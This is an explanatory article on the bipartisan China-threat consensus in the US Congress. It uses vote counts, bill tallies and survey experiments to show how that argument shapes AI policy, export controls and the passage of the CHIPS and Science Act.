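# The China threat as common ground in the US Congress, and its effect on AI policy

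## How China became a subject both parties in Congress agree on

The China consensus is the broad agreement between Republicans and Democrats in the United States Congress that China is a serious rival. It formed between about 2016 and 2020 and has held, at least in general terms, while the parties have agreed on little else. Members of Congress use it to win votes for particular measures, arguing that the country needs them because China is a danger to the United States or is about to overtake it. This argument, the China threat narrative, has accompanied laws on semiconductors, social media and foreign investment, and many proposals on artificial intelligence (AI). It is less clear whether the parties also agree on what to do about China, or how the argument affects questions that have little to do with China, such as how to regulate AI companies at home.

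### Why most bills die, and how some get through

Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress and pass a few hundred. Each bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and most stop there, because the chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote and need not take up any. Technology bills face an extra difficulty because several chairs may be able to delay them or demand changes. An AI bill, for example, may fall partly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, partly to Judiciary, and partly to Science or Foreign Affairs. A bill that clears committee then needs time on the floor. In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, decide what comes up and which amendments members may offer. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule. Leaders seldom spend floor time on a bill that splits their own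 party, even when most of the chamber would vote for it.

Because of the filibuster, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before a final vote, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Some budget bills need only a simple majority, but the rules for them exclude most regulation. A bill setting duties for AI companies therefore needs votes from both parties, which disagree about regulation.

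A bill can avoid many of these obstacles in two ways. House leaders can bring it up under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, so it works only for bills with wide support in both parties. Members can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year or cannot let fail. The most important of these is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law on military programs that Congress has passed every year since 1961. By the final vote, a member who dislikes one provision can stop it only by voting against the whole defense bill.

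A bill against Chinese conduct suits both routes, since it has a good chance of winning two-thirds of the House and is easily treated as a defense matter. In *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chivvis and Miller (2023) found that most China bills that reached a vote passed with little or no debate, partly because staff from both parties settle the text beforehand. They also found that the defense bill carried China measures only loosely related to defense. The versions then before the House and Senate included limits on the production of Chinese films, provisions on fentanyl and electric vehicle supply chains, measures against Confucius Institutes (Chinese government-backed language and culture centers) and proposed sanctions on a virology laboratory in Wuhan.

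### From engagement to rivalry

In the 1990s the majority view in Congress was close to the opposite of today's. The president renewed China's normal tariff treatment each year, and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal, which gave critics of China's human rights record a yearly chance to object. In 2000 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to make the treatment permanent as part of China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The House agreed by 237 votes to 197 and the Senate by 83 to 15. Both parties were divided. In the House, 73 Democrats joined 164 Republicans in favor, while labor's allies, human rights advocates and anti-communist conservatives voted against.

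To win over skeptics, Congress created two bodies that year to watch China. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, whose members come from both chambers and the administration, monitors human rights and the rule of law. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made up of twelve outside experts appointed by congressional leaders, reports each year on trade and security. In 2024 it urged Congress to fund a crash program to build human-level AI. Congress created this second commission through the annual defense bill, an early example of attaching China policy to must-pass legislation.

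Some of the people who took part in that fight were still in the House in January 2023 and spoke about it in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023). Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat, said he had belonged to the consensus of 25 years earlier that the world economy could absorb communist China, and that over the last 20 years China had "taken a wrong turn". Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican who had held two hearings against China's entry into the WTO, said nobody had listened. The earlier bipartisan consensus favored bringing China into the world economy and ended when its predictions failed, so the present one may not be permanent either.

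The shift came in the mid-2010s. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces it to China's cyberattack on the federal government's personnel office, its theft of American companies' intellectual property, its provocations in the South China Sea and, later, its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Heer (2025), in *Washington's Dangerous China Consensus*, a critical column in The Nation, dates the official change to 2016, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a return to "great-power competition". Donald Trump's first administration then put hostility to China at the center of its foreign policy.

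In 2018, Congress passed two laws that still shape technology policy, both as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. The first expanded the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The committee had looked mainly at takeovers, but could now also review some minority stakes in firms with sensitive technology or data. The second created a permanent legal basis for export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. Presidents had for years kept these controls in force with emergency powers. Later limits on selling AI chips to China are based on the second law.

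The COVID-19 pandemic hardened opinion on China and also produced an early failure of bipartisanship. Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican leader in the House, had spent nine months negotiating a joint China task force with the Democrats. By his account, they pulled out the night before the announcement. Republicans went ahead alone in May 2020 and produced more than 400 recommendations. The consensus on China was in place before AI became its main subject, and AI had only a small part in the recommendations. Kuntz notes that the technology chapter was mostly about Chinese equipment for 5G phone networks and included AI in a list of "technologies of tomorrow".

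### China as a unifier

Politicians have spoken openly about China as a source of national unity. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, said in 2019 that "in a country so divided", what "pulls it together is China". Joe Biden said as president in 2023 that "winning the competition with China should unite all of us". Heer cites both remarks as evidence that leaders want an enemy to unite the country. Bannon's remark can also be read as a forecast, which proved accurate. Before the 2020 campaign he told Jun Mai of the South China Morning Post that Beijing should not try to wait Trump out, because a Democrat would be just as tough.

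Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who went on to shape Biden's Asia policy, offered a more hopeful version of the idea in 2020. They argued that foreign competitors had often pushed the United States to improve itself, as the Cold War brought highways, universities and the moon landing. Heer, drawing on a book by the scholars Van Jackson and Michael Brenes, answers that the Cold War also brought proxy wars, domestic repression and military spending that deepened inequality. Both sides assume that a foreign rival can move Congress to act on domestic matters, but they disagree about what Congress then does.

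Members also face political pressure to agree. Stephanie Murphy, then a Democratic representative from Florida, said in 2022 that no politician in either party could risk looking soft on China, and that this pushed members toward politics rather than smart policy. Chivvis and Miller heard much the same from congressional staff. They describe moderates who share the concern about Beijing but hesitate to question the consensus, partly because it is one of the last things the parties share. This makes it harder to judge how widely members agree, since some who voted yes may have kept their doubts to themselves.

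### A committee that investigates but cannot legislate

After becoming Speaker, McCarthy revived his plan. On January 10, 2023, the House voted 365 to 65 to set up a special panel on the United States' rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the Select Committee on China. All 219 Republicans who voted were in favor, and Democrats split 146 to 65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 10, 2023* (2023). The same day, the House voted 221 to 211, with no member crossing party lines, to set up another investigative panel, on what Republicans called the weaponization of the federal government.

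*H. Res. 11* (2023), the House resolution that created the select committee, gives it no legislative jurisdiction, so it cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor. It may investigate, hold hearings, publish reports and submit recommendations to the standing committees, which can ignore them but often have not. Chivvis and Miller report that many of the select committee's ten proposals on Taiwan and Pacific defense soon appeared in the House and Senate versions of the next defense bill.

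McCarthy told the House there was "bipartisan consensus that the era of trusting Communist China is over". Democrats objected mostly to the committee and rarely to the idea that China was a threat. Hank Johnson of Georgia and Mark Takano of California, who both voted no, said existing committees could do the work. Judy Chu of California warned that careless language about China leads to violence against Asian Americans, and recalled the killing of Vincent Chin in Detroit in the 1980s, when the rival was Japan. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts voted yes but said, among other reservations, that a committee focused on China's economic, technological and military challenge could distract the House from building a broader approach to the same problems.

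The House renewed the committee for 2025 and 2026. Democrats won the chamber in November 2026, and their decision in January on whether to keep the committee will test the consensus. Gregory Meeks, the New York Democrat in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to bring it under Foreign Affairs, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Doshi and Michael Wessel, a longtime trade adviser, argue against this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They say that each standing committee handles only part of China policy, and that the select committee gave other members a head start on bills about outbound investment and small untaxed imports. They concede that it has generally followed the priorities of the majority that created it.

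### One race, many policies

The China threat narrative now centers on the AI race, the idea that the United States and China are competing to be first to gain a decisive lead in AI. In April 2026, Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* surveyed what members of Congress were using the phrase for.

Republicans most often used the China threat to argue for less regulation. The Trump administration wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that American companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead. In January 2026, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, cited an "AI arms race with China" in support of a bill that would let the president waive some environmental rules for refineries of critical minerals, which chipmakers need. He had earlier argued for faster broadband permits by comparing how quickly the two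 countries build high-speed rail. Andy Barr, also of Kentucky, a coal state, pointed to China's new coal-fired plants and called for more American coal to power data centers.

Democrats also cited the AI race to criticize the administration. Meeks said there seemed to be "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race", and on those grounds he objected to the administration's decision to let certain less advanced AI chips go to China and called for tighter controls. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs Foreign Affairs, cited the race in support of a bill requiring some chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location. Outside Congress, Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, defended unpopular data centers by asking whether AI would develop in the United States or in "communist China". Semafor's *China's AI threat becomes bipartisan issue* (2025)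 noted that Trump had been making the same argument.

Some of these policies are compatible, such as looser permits at home and tighter controls abroad. But people cite the race with China to support opposite policies on chip exports. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Roll Call that one school wants to stop China from developing the technology, while another wants to sell China American products to keep it dependent on them. Chip hawks also sometimes support talks with China. In September 2026, Meeks helped lead 26 Democrats in calling for AI diplomacy with Beijing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

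Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained at a January hearing that members "just keep saying" the US is in a race with China, and asked what strategies they had. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that people use the idea of a race to win support for policies that should be judged on their own merits, including federal override of state laws, faster construction and export controls. The claim that the US is in a race doesn't give legislators the threat assessment they need to choose among such policies. That would be a specific, checkable statement of what China can do, intends to do and has done, with the evidence.

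### Three claims and what would test them

The first claim about the consensus is that China reliably produces bipartisan agreement. Large majorities on China bills are some evidence for this. Majorities that lasted through a change of president, or that held when a measure hurt an important industry or the president opposed it, would be stronger evidence. The claim would be weaker if members agreed about the danger but split by party over the remedy. *Countering Partisanship and Threat Inflation in U.S.-China Policy* (Myrick, Eng and Weinberg) predicts a worse outcome, in which party conflict eventually takes over China policy, as it has other foreign policy issues, and each party calls the other soft and exaggerates the threat to prove its own toughness.

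The substitution claim is that Congress enacts a measure against China in place of a broader domestic measure on the same problem that lacks the votes. Showing this requires a broader bill that had real supporters and failed, and some sign that members settled for the China measure instead. Even then, nothing may have been lost if the broader bill was never going to pass. The substitution does harm if the narrow law removed the pressure to pass the broader one, but that is much harder to establish.

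The crowding-out charge is that talk of China takes time or legitimacy from AI's harms at home and from the facts about China itself. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Roll Call, 80 percent of respondents were concerned about AI. Good evidence for the charge would be members using the race with China to dismiss a domestic safeguard, or a hearing on such safeguards turning into one on China. Domestic bills that advance when talk of China is at its loudest would count against it, as would bills that fail for other reasons, such as industry lobbying or a dispute between committees. Accounts conflict on whether the facts about China are neglected. Kuntz finds that officials rarely spell out what they fear from a China equipped with AI, whereas Doshi and Wessel complain that the Select Committee has studied China's conduct far more closely than what the United States must do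 to strengthen itself.

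## How much agreement on China there is, measured in bills, votes and experiments

Bills about China suggest only partial agreement between the parties. They attract sponsors from both sides fairly often but become law no more often than other bills. *All Bark and No Bite?*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 576 bills with China-related content introduced between January 2023 and mid-2024, more than in earlier Congresses. Of these, 249 (43 percent) had sponsors from both parties. The House passed 25, and five (about 1 percent) became law.

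CSIS counts 12 China bills enacted in the Congress of 2019 and 2020 and four in the next one, so the many new bills did not bring more laws. These figures are rough. CSIS's *Thunder Out of Congress on China* had already reached 12 in August 2020, and that December Congress passed another major China law, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which can force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges if US inspectors cannot check their audits. The 12 also include four yearly spending or defense acts with some China provisions. Seven dealt mainly with China: three on Hong Kong, two on keeping Chinese equipment out of phone networks, one on Taiwan and one on the Uyghurs.

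### What passes inside larger bills

Counting bills misses much of what Congress enacts on China, because members attach it to bills on other subjects. The U.S.-China Business Council, a trade group, found about 200 provisions related to China in the defense act for fiscal year 2024, most of them about what the Pentagon may buy. That act would count at most once in a tally of laws. Chivvis and Miller counted 32 mentions of China in the act for fiscal year 2018 and 268 in the one for 2023. The law forcing the sale of TikTok, the best-known China measure of the period, passed as part of an emergency spending package for Ukraine.

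A vote for the whole defense act is weak evidence that a member supports any one of those 200 provisions. Votes on separate bills are better evidence, and the House held many in September 2024, when Republican leaders brought up 25 bills in a "China Week." Some passed with almost no opposition. Straight Arrow News' *Congress tries to counter China's cheating, theft with new bills* reported a vote of 413 to 3 for a bill requiring the president to certify each year that Hong Kong's trade offices in the United States still deserve their legal privileges. The Asia Group's *The 119th Congress and China* (2025) reported that a bill against Chinese drones passed on a voice vote.

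Other China bills that week divided the House. It voted 306 to 81 for the BIOSECURE Act, which would keep federal money from certain Chinese biotechnology companies. It voted 237 to 180 to revive a Justice Department program against Chinese espionage, which the Biden administration had ended after complaints that it singled out scientists of Chinese descent, and 217 to 192 for tighter limits on tax credits for electric cars with Chinese battery parts. Most Democrats voted no on the last two. The parties split when a bill touched an existing domestic dispute, over civil rights or electric cars.

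Even an overwhelming vote can take years to produce a law. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to make American firms report certain investments in Chinese technology. Some free-trade Republicans objected, including Patrick McHenry, then chair of the House Financial Services Committee, and negotiators left the measure out of that year's defense act. Congress did not write limits on such investment into law until December 2025, when it included them in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, along with a version of the BIOSECURE Act (Zhang 2026, *A Congress Approaching Midterms that Reacts to Turbulent U.S.-China Relations*).

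The parties can also agree on a goal but not on how to reach it. Members of both wanted to change the "de minimis" exemption, which let packages worth up to $800 enter the country duty-free and which Chinese online retailers used heavily. A House committee approved a bill in April 2024 on a party-line vote, and talks with the Senate then stalled. Congress repealed the exemption in 2025, in a budget law that passed with no Democratic votes.

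### Who signs a bill before it reaches the floor

Another reason roll-call votes overstate agreement is that the most divisive China bills seldom reach the floor. Cosponsorship, in which members sign their names to a colleague's bill, happens earlier, and party leaders have less control over it. China Focus' *Speaking With One Voice?* covers all 422 non-budget bills related to China that were introduced in the House from 2005 to 2021. It counts a bill as bipartisan if at least 20 percent of its cosponsors came from the party opposite the sponsor's.

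By that standard, none of the broad subjects (human rights, security, the economy, Taiwan and COVID-19) drew reliably more bipartisan support than the others, because agreement varied so much within each one.

| Aim of the bill | Bills | Bipartisan |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the Uyghurs | 11 | 10 |
| Win Taiwan observer status at the World Health Organization | 4 | 3 |
| Support Tibet | 24 | 12 |
| Resume bilateral relations with Taiwan | 6 | 2 |

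Republicans introduced 22 bills about COVID-19 and China in 2019 and 2020, and 19 of them had only Republican cosponsors. Sponsors far from the political center found it harder to win support from the other party, even on China. Some of the numbers in the table are very small, and members who didn't cosponsor a bill didn't always oppose it, since some sponsors hardly seek cosponsors. Still, these limitations alone can't explain the large gap between these figures and the near-unanimous floor votes.

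The Uyghur bills are the best evidence for the claim that China produces agreement. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 bars imports from the Xinjiang region unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labor. Some businesses objected to its scope, but Chivvis and Miller report that it passed almost unanimously. Members were willing to impose costs on American companies, which a resolution criticizing Beijing does not require.

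Scholars who think the consensus is real use a different measure. In *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, Carothers and Sun examined 638 China bills from 2013 to 2023 and identified those supported by at least 10 percent of each party's members in one chamber. The number of such bills rose sharply from 2019, and more of them ordered the government to do something. Nearly all would also have met a 25 percent threshold. This is compatible with the cosponsorship findings, because the number of widely supported bills can grow while many others attract only one party. In a comparison with Iran, Carothers and Sun found that after Trump left the nuclear agreement, no bill demanding substantive action on Iran alone won even 10 percent support from both parties. They conclude that a foreign adversary unites Congress when it threatens American predominance in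 the world as well as American security.

Xie, who studied China bills from 1973 to 2005, found that the parties agreed most of the time on roll calls about China even before the present consensus, when much of Congress favored trade and engagement. He also found that a Republican House facing a Democratic president produced many more China bills. Republicans also held the House under a Democratic president in 2023 and 2024, when members introduced the 576 bills CSIS counted, so part of that surge may reflect ordinary opposition to a president.

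### Since 2025, mostly Republican bills

Republicans have introduced most of the China bills in the Congress that began in January 2025. In *The 119th Congress's Emerging Legislative Blueprint on China*, Zhang (2025) reports that members had introduced 564 bills and resolutions mentioning China by early August 2025, of which he judged 247 substantive. Republicans sponsored 199 of those and Democrats 48, and none had become law. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* has similar totals for the first half of that year, with 188 China bills from Republicans across both chambers and 46 from Democrats.

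From August to December, members introduced another 365 items that mentioned China, 337 from Republicans and 28 from Democrats. China's share of all new legislation rose from about 4.5 percent to 6.8 percent, while a 43-day government shutdown slowed other legislation. Zhang attributes the partisan imbalance partly to Republican control of both chambers and partly to Democrats' preoccupation with the budget fight. The figures cover only lead sponsors, so they are weak evidence of how Democrats would vote on China bills.

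Sponsorship was most evenly split between the parties on technology. Democrats sponsored 12 of the 30 substantive bills on cutting technological ties with China in the first seven months of 2025. Only three of the 30 had passed the House by August, all with Republican sponsors, and none of the three had passed the Senate. As in earlier years, measures like these passed as part of the defense act, which in December included rules on military AI and a ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in defense and intelligence systems.

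### Does a common enemy unite the parties?

The hope that China will bring Americans together draws on an older idea in political science, the external threat hypothesis, which holds that a dangerous foreign enemy reduces conflict between parties at home. Its main example is the Cold War, when Republicans and Democrats cooperated more on foreign policy than they have since. In 2012 two scholars predicted on this basis that polarization in the United States would gradually fall as China rose.

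Myrick, in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), points out that the Cold War is poor evidence that external threats unite the parties, because scholars used that one case both to build the theory and to test it. The Cold War also ended at about the same time as other changes that drove the parties apart, such as the South's move to the Republicans and stricter party discipline in Congress. She therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on comparing whole eras.

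Myrick first distinguished two kinds of polarization. Preference polarization is the distance between the parties' positions on an issue. A threat might reduce it because both parties receive the same alarming information, and because the opposition defers to a president who knows more about the danger. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party and its supporters, whatever the issue. A threat might reduce that by making people think of themselves as Americans first. She ran three studies, one on Congress and two on the public.

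For Congress she used speeches, because votes on particular adversaries are rare. Between 2000 and 2015 members made 4,468 speeches that mentioned North Korea but held only 18 roll-call votes on it. She collected speeches from 1873 to 2017 about the 30 countries that had set off security crises for the United States, 71 crises in all. A computer program then predicted each speaker's party from the words alone. A score of 0.5, no better than chance, would mean that the parties talked about the country in the same way, and a score of 1 would mean that every prediction was correct.

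If threats united Congress, the partisanship score would have dropped when a country caused a crisis. On average it dropped by at most about 0.01, from a typical level of about 0.73, and in two of three versions of the analysis the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Crises before 1940 accounted for most of the effect. Since the 1970s, speeches about crises have become more partisan along with everything else in Congress. The score does not distinguish policy disputes from differences in vocabulary, but the highest-scoring cases were real disputes, including those over Libya after the 2012 attack on the American consulate in Benghazi and the 2007 decision to send more troops to Iraq.

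Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys of the public from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap in approval of the president between his own party and the other one. The gap shrank during crises by roughly a fifth of its usual variation, but by the next survey, often only a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Election years widened the gap by two to four times as much as crises narrowed it.

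### The same warning from different mouths

The last of Myrick's studies dealt with China directly. In June 2019 she surveyed 2,500 American adults and gave four in five of them a short summary of a real report by US intelligence agencies. The others read nothing and served as a comparison group. The summary warned that China was expanding its military and economic influence, spying on Americans and able to attack power grids and gas pipelines. Half of those who read it were told that the report came from nonpartisan experts. The other half were told that it came from the Trump administration and were shown a picture of Trump. Both descriptions were accurate. Some versions added that a coming "ideological battle" with China threatened democracy around the world.

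When the warning came from experts, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on whether China was a threat, and the gap between them was about a third of its size in the comparison group. When the same warning came from Trump, the gap was twice as large as in the comparison group, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats' views did not change. Trump's warning also widened the party gap in support for using military force against China by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. The experts' warning did not bring the parties closer together on force.

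No version of the text about China made people like the other party more. Respondents rated their own party an average of 53 points higher than the other on a scale of 0 to 100, and reading about China reduced that gap by one to three points, too little to count as a real change. Adding the ideological threat to the text did not narrow the gap either.

Two political scientists repeated the experiment in September 2023 and got a different result on policy. They gave 3,335 Republicans and Democrats a warning from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, or no warning at all, then asked about four policies: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. All 24 estimated effects, one for each combination of party, policy and messenger, were toward tougher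 policies, including those for Democrats who read Trump's warning and Republicans who read Biden's. One strong Democrat wrote that they did not trust much that came from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

The two parties moved by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. It changed by a statistically significant amount in only one of 12 comparisons. In that one, Biden's warning raised support for limiting scientific exchange by 0.24 points more among Democrats than among Republicans on a five-point scale, which brought the parties closer. Trump's warning may have widened the gap on military spending slightly, but this result was not statistically significant. Dislike of the other party did not fall on any of the four measures.

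The researchers think the results differed from those in 2019 because both parties saw China as more of a threat by 2023, so people already believed the warnings they heard from the other side. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect, because the clearest partisan effect in 2019 was on whether people saw China as a threat, and the 2023 warnings hardly changed answers to that question. In both experiments, warning people about China did not make them like their political opponents more.

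*Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) reports a series of survey experiments that used vivid warnings, with images and dramatic detail. The warnings reduced polarization only when respondents also learned that Republican and Democratic policymakers agreed on how serious the threat was. But this combination also made people more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. If these results carry over to politics outside a survey, politicians have to agree first, and leaders can't create that agreement simply by describing the danger more vividly. Unity of this kind may also make a war easier to start.

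### Wide agreement on the danger, less on the response

Polls show a similar pattern. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Myrick cites a Chicago Council on Global Affairs report which found that most Republicans and most Democrats saw China as a threat, but the parties differed greatly on how to respond. They also differed among respondents in the 2023 experiment who read no warning, where Republicans were more in favor of military spending, limits on scientific exchange and cuts in trade with China.

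Members of Congress also sound more alike on China than they act. China Data Lab's *Congress Tweets* compared the tone of the two parties' posts about China by topic and found significant differences on only two topics, Chinese fentanyl in the United States and the budget. But two people who both call China dangerous can want different laws if one is worried about American factories and the other about the Uyghurs. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* studied CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often described a threat to the United States, and CNN a threat to other countries and international institutions.

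Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, go further and argue that the consensus was always overstated. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,931 members of the public and about 1,270 experts, including former senior officials from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations. They asked how far respondents saw China's Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building ports, railways and power lines abroad, as a threat to American interests. They report only weak evidence of a consensus. This finding is limited because a person can fear China's military or spying without seeing the initiative as much of a threat. They also surveyed no sitting members of Congress. They recommend deciding issue by issue where the United States should compete with China and where it should cooperate.

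Members of Congress agree more that China is a threat than on what to do about it. Agreement is strongest on defense, sanctions and human rights abroad, where tough measures rarely run into an existing party dispute. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) lists much the same subjects as fairly bipartisan and adds investment in technology, though she says politicians still argue over where the money should go. She also describes a survey of 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election, in which people tended to approve of a response to a foreign crisis by a president from their own party and disapprove of the identical response by a president from the other party.

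The president's position may now be influencing how Congress acts on China. Zhang and Kim (2026), in *A Congress Reacting to an Executive-Led U.S.-China Relationship*, found that members introduced 67 significant China bills in the first half of 2026, but that few made much progress. They argue that Republicans, who for years had pushed presidents to be tougher on China, were now more inclined to work within the policy of a Republican president who wanted steadier relations with Beijing. Only three of the 67 bills were mainly about trade, where Trump was trying to ease tensions. By contrast, members introduced ten bills to strengthen American commitments to Taiwan, though none in June, the month after Trump visited China.

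## How China carried the CHIPS and Science Act

In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for semiconductor factories in the United States and for chip research. Semiconductors, or chips, run nearly all electronic equipment, from cars to missiles. Supporters in both parties had argued for two years that the country needed the law to compete with China. The law is a good test of how persuasive that argument was, because Republicans who backed it had to vote for a large subsidy to one industry, which most Republicans had long opposed.

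### From the Senate gym to a China package

The law began as two bills introduced in 2020. The first came out of a conversation in the Senate gym between Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Thomas (2022), in *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*, reports that Schumer thought a big research program could address both parties' worry about China's growing technological strength. Their Endless Frontier Act proposed giving the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research at universities, $100 billion over five years to work on technologies such as AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, sponsored it in the House, but neither chamber voted on it that year.

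The second bill, the CHIPS for America Act, offered subsidies for chip factories. Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in June 2020. Congress put a version of it into that year's defense act, which became law on January 1, 2021. That version created a grant program but did not fund it.

Schumer became majority leader that month and soon told committee chairs to draft a package to "outcompete China". *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill* (Ambrose, 2021) describes how the Senate Commerce Committee cut the new NSF money from $100 billion to $29 billion and moved $17 billion to the Energy Department's laboratories. Young accused the laboratories' supporters of looking after local interests, though he later accepted the change. Schumer then merged the bill with legislation from five other committees to form the 2,376-page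 US Innovation and Competition Act.

The package's $52 billion for chips was a direct appropriation, which the government could spend once the bill became law. Most of the research money was only authorized, meaning that the bill set targets and later Congresses would decide each year how much to provide.

The Senate passed the package on June 8, 2021, by 68 votes to 32. Nineteen Republicans voted for it and 31 against. Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote no. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2021), Young said the bill was about "countering the threat that the Chinese Communist Party presents to this country", and also about Americans whose towns felt hollowed out. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, argued for a yes vote because of competition with China and because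 universities in small states like his would get more research money.

Minutes before the Senate voted, Schumer told senators that the United States spent less than half as much as China on basic research as a share of the economy. In fact, the United States spent about 0.5 percent and China about 0.15 percent.

### Republicans who accepted the premise and voted no

For decades Republicans had resisted industrial policy, in which the government gives money to chosen industries. In the 2000s Congress closed the Advanced Technology Program, a much smaller effort to help companies bring new technology to market, after the parties disagreed over whether the government should do such things at all. Thomas attributes Republican support for chip subsidies to worries about the concentration of chipmaking in Asia and to the prospect of billions in private investment in states such as Texas and Ohio.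 By 2022 Wicker could read out endorsements in the Senate from three senior officials of Trump's first administration, Robert Lighthizer, Mike Pompeo and Robert O'Brien. Lighthizer, the former trade representative, called the competition with China "existential" and said technology and chips would decide it.

Many Republicans agreed that China was a threat but opposed the spending. Rick Scott of Florida said there was "clearly an urgent need" to address the threat from Communist China, then objected that the 2021 bill would add more than $250 billion to the debt. Rand Paul of Kentucky said the debt would make the country weaker.

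China Focus' *Understanding Legislative Trends* names the leading China hawks in that Congress. Of the Republican senators it names, Tom Cotton, Marco Rubio, Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Ted Cruz and Rick Scott voted against both the 2021 bill and the final law, while Lindsey Graham voted for both. Gallagher, the Republican who had sponsored the Endless Frontier Act in the House and later became the first chair of the Select Committee on China, did not vote for the final law. Alarm about China was therefore a poor guide to how a senator would vote on spending money to compete with it. Not every no vote was about money, though, since some of these senators also thought the bill was too weak on China, for instance in protecting research from theft.

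### The House writes its own bill

Democrats on the House Science Committee were less enthusiastic about the China argument. Their chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, wrote that competition with China might be "a rallying cry for politicians" but did not inspire students and scholars who wanted to solve problems in their own communities. Her committee's NSF bill covered a range of social problems, including some that technology alone could not solve. According to *House Passes COMPETES Act, Setting Up Negotiations With Senate* (Ambrose, 2022), the committee's Democrats deliberately avoided presenting their work only as a response to China.

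House leaders combined 13 bipartisan science bills with the same $52 billion for chips, $45 billion for supply chains and many provisions on trade, immigration and foreign policy that Republicans had no part in writing. The resulting bill, the America COMPETES Act, passed the House on February 4, 2022, by 222 votes to 210. The only Republican to vote for it was Adam Kinzinger of Illinois, who was not running again, and the only Democrat to vote against it was Stephanie Murphy of Florida, who had complained about the pressure to look tough on China.

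By then each party was using China to attack the other. Speaker Nancy Pelosi said the bill would hold China accountable for genocide and slave labor. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leader, called it the "America Concedes Act". Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the senior Republican on the Science Committee, had helped write the science bills and said Pelosi had "hijacked" them to pass a Democratic wish list.

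### How the law nearly failed in July 2022

Talks between the chambers had made little progress by June 30, 2022, when Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, threatened to block the China package. He wanted Democrats to drop a separate bill on taxes, climate and health care, which they planned to pass under budget rules that require only a simple majority. Republicans then left the talks. McConnell had voted for the 2021 bill and would vote for the final one, but he was willing to risk the China package to stop a domestic bill.

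The obstacle seemed to disappear in mid-July, when Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote was essential, said he would support only a narrow health bill. Senators kept the chip money and the science provisions that negotiators had agreed on, and the Senate passed them 64 to 33 on July 27. Hours later Schumer and Manchin announced a deal on the larger bill after all, with $369 billion for climate and energy. Cornyn, who had worked on the chip subsidies from the start, called this a "betrayal".

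House Republican leaders had planned to let members vote as they liked, but that evening they urged a no vote. Lucas voted no, saying he was proud of the research provisions but could not ignore the other bill. The House passed the act the next day, 243 to 187, and Biden signed it on August 9.

| Bill | Chamber and date | Vote | Republicans in favor | Democratic caucus opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
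| US Innovation and Competition Act | Senate, June 8, 2021 | 68–32 | 19 | 1 (Sanders) |
| America COMPETES Act | House, February 4, 2022 | 222–210 | 1 | 1 (Murphy) |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Senate, July 27, 2022 | 64–33 | 17 | 1 (Sanders) |
| CHIPS and Science Act | House, July 28, 2022 | 243–187 | 24 | 0 (one voted "present") |

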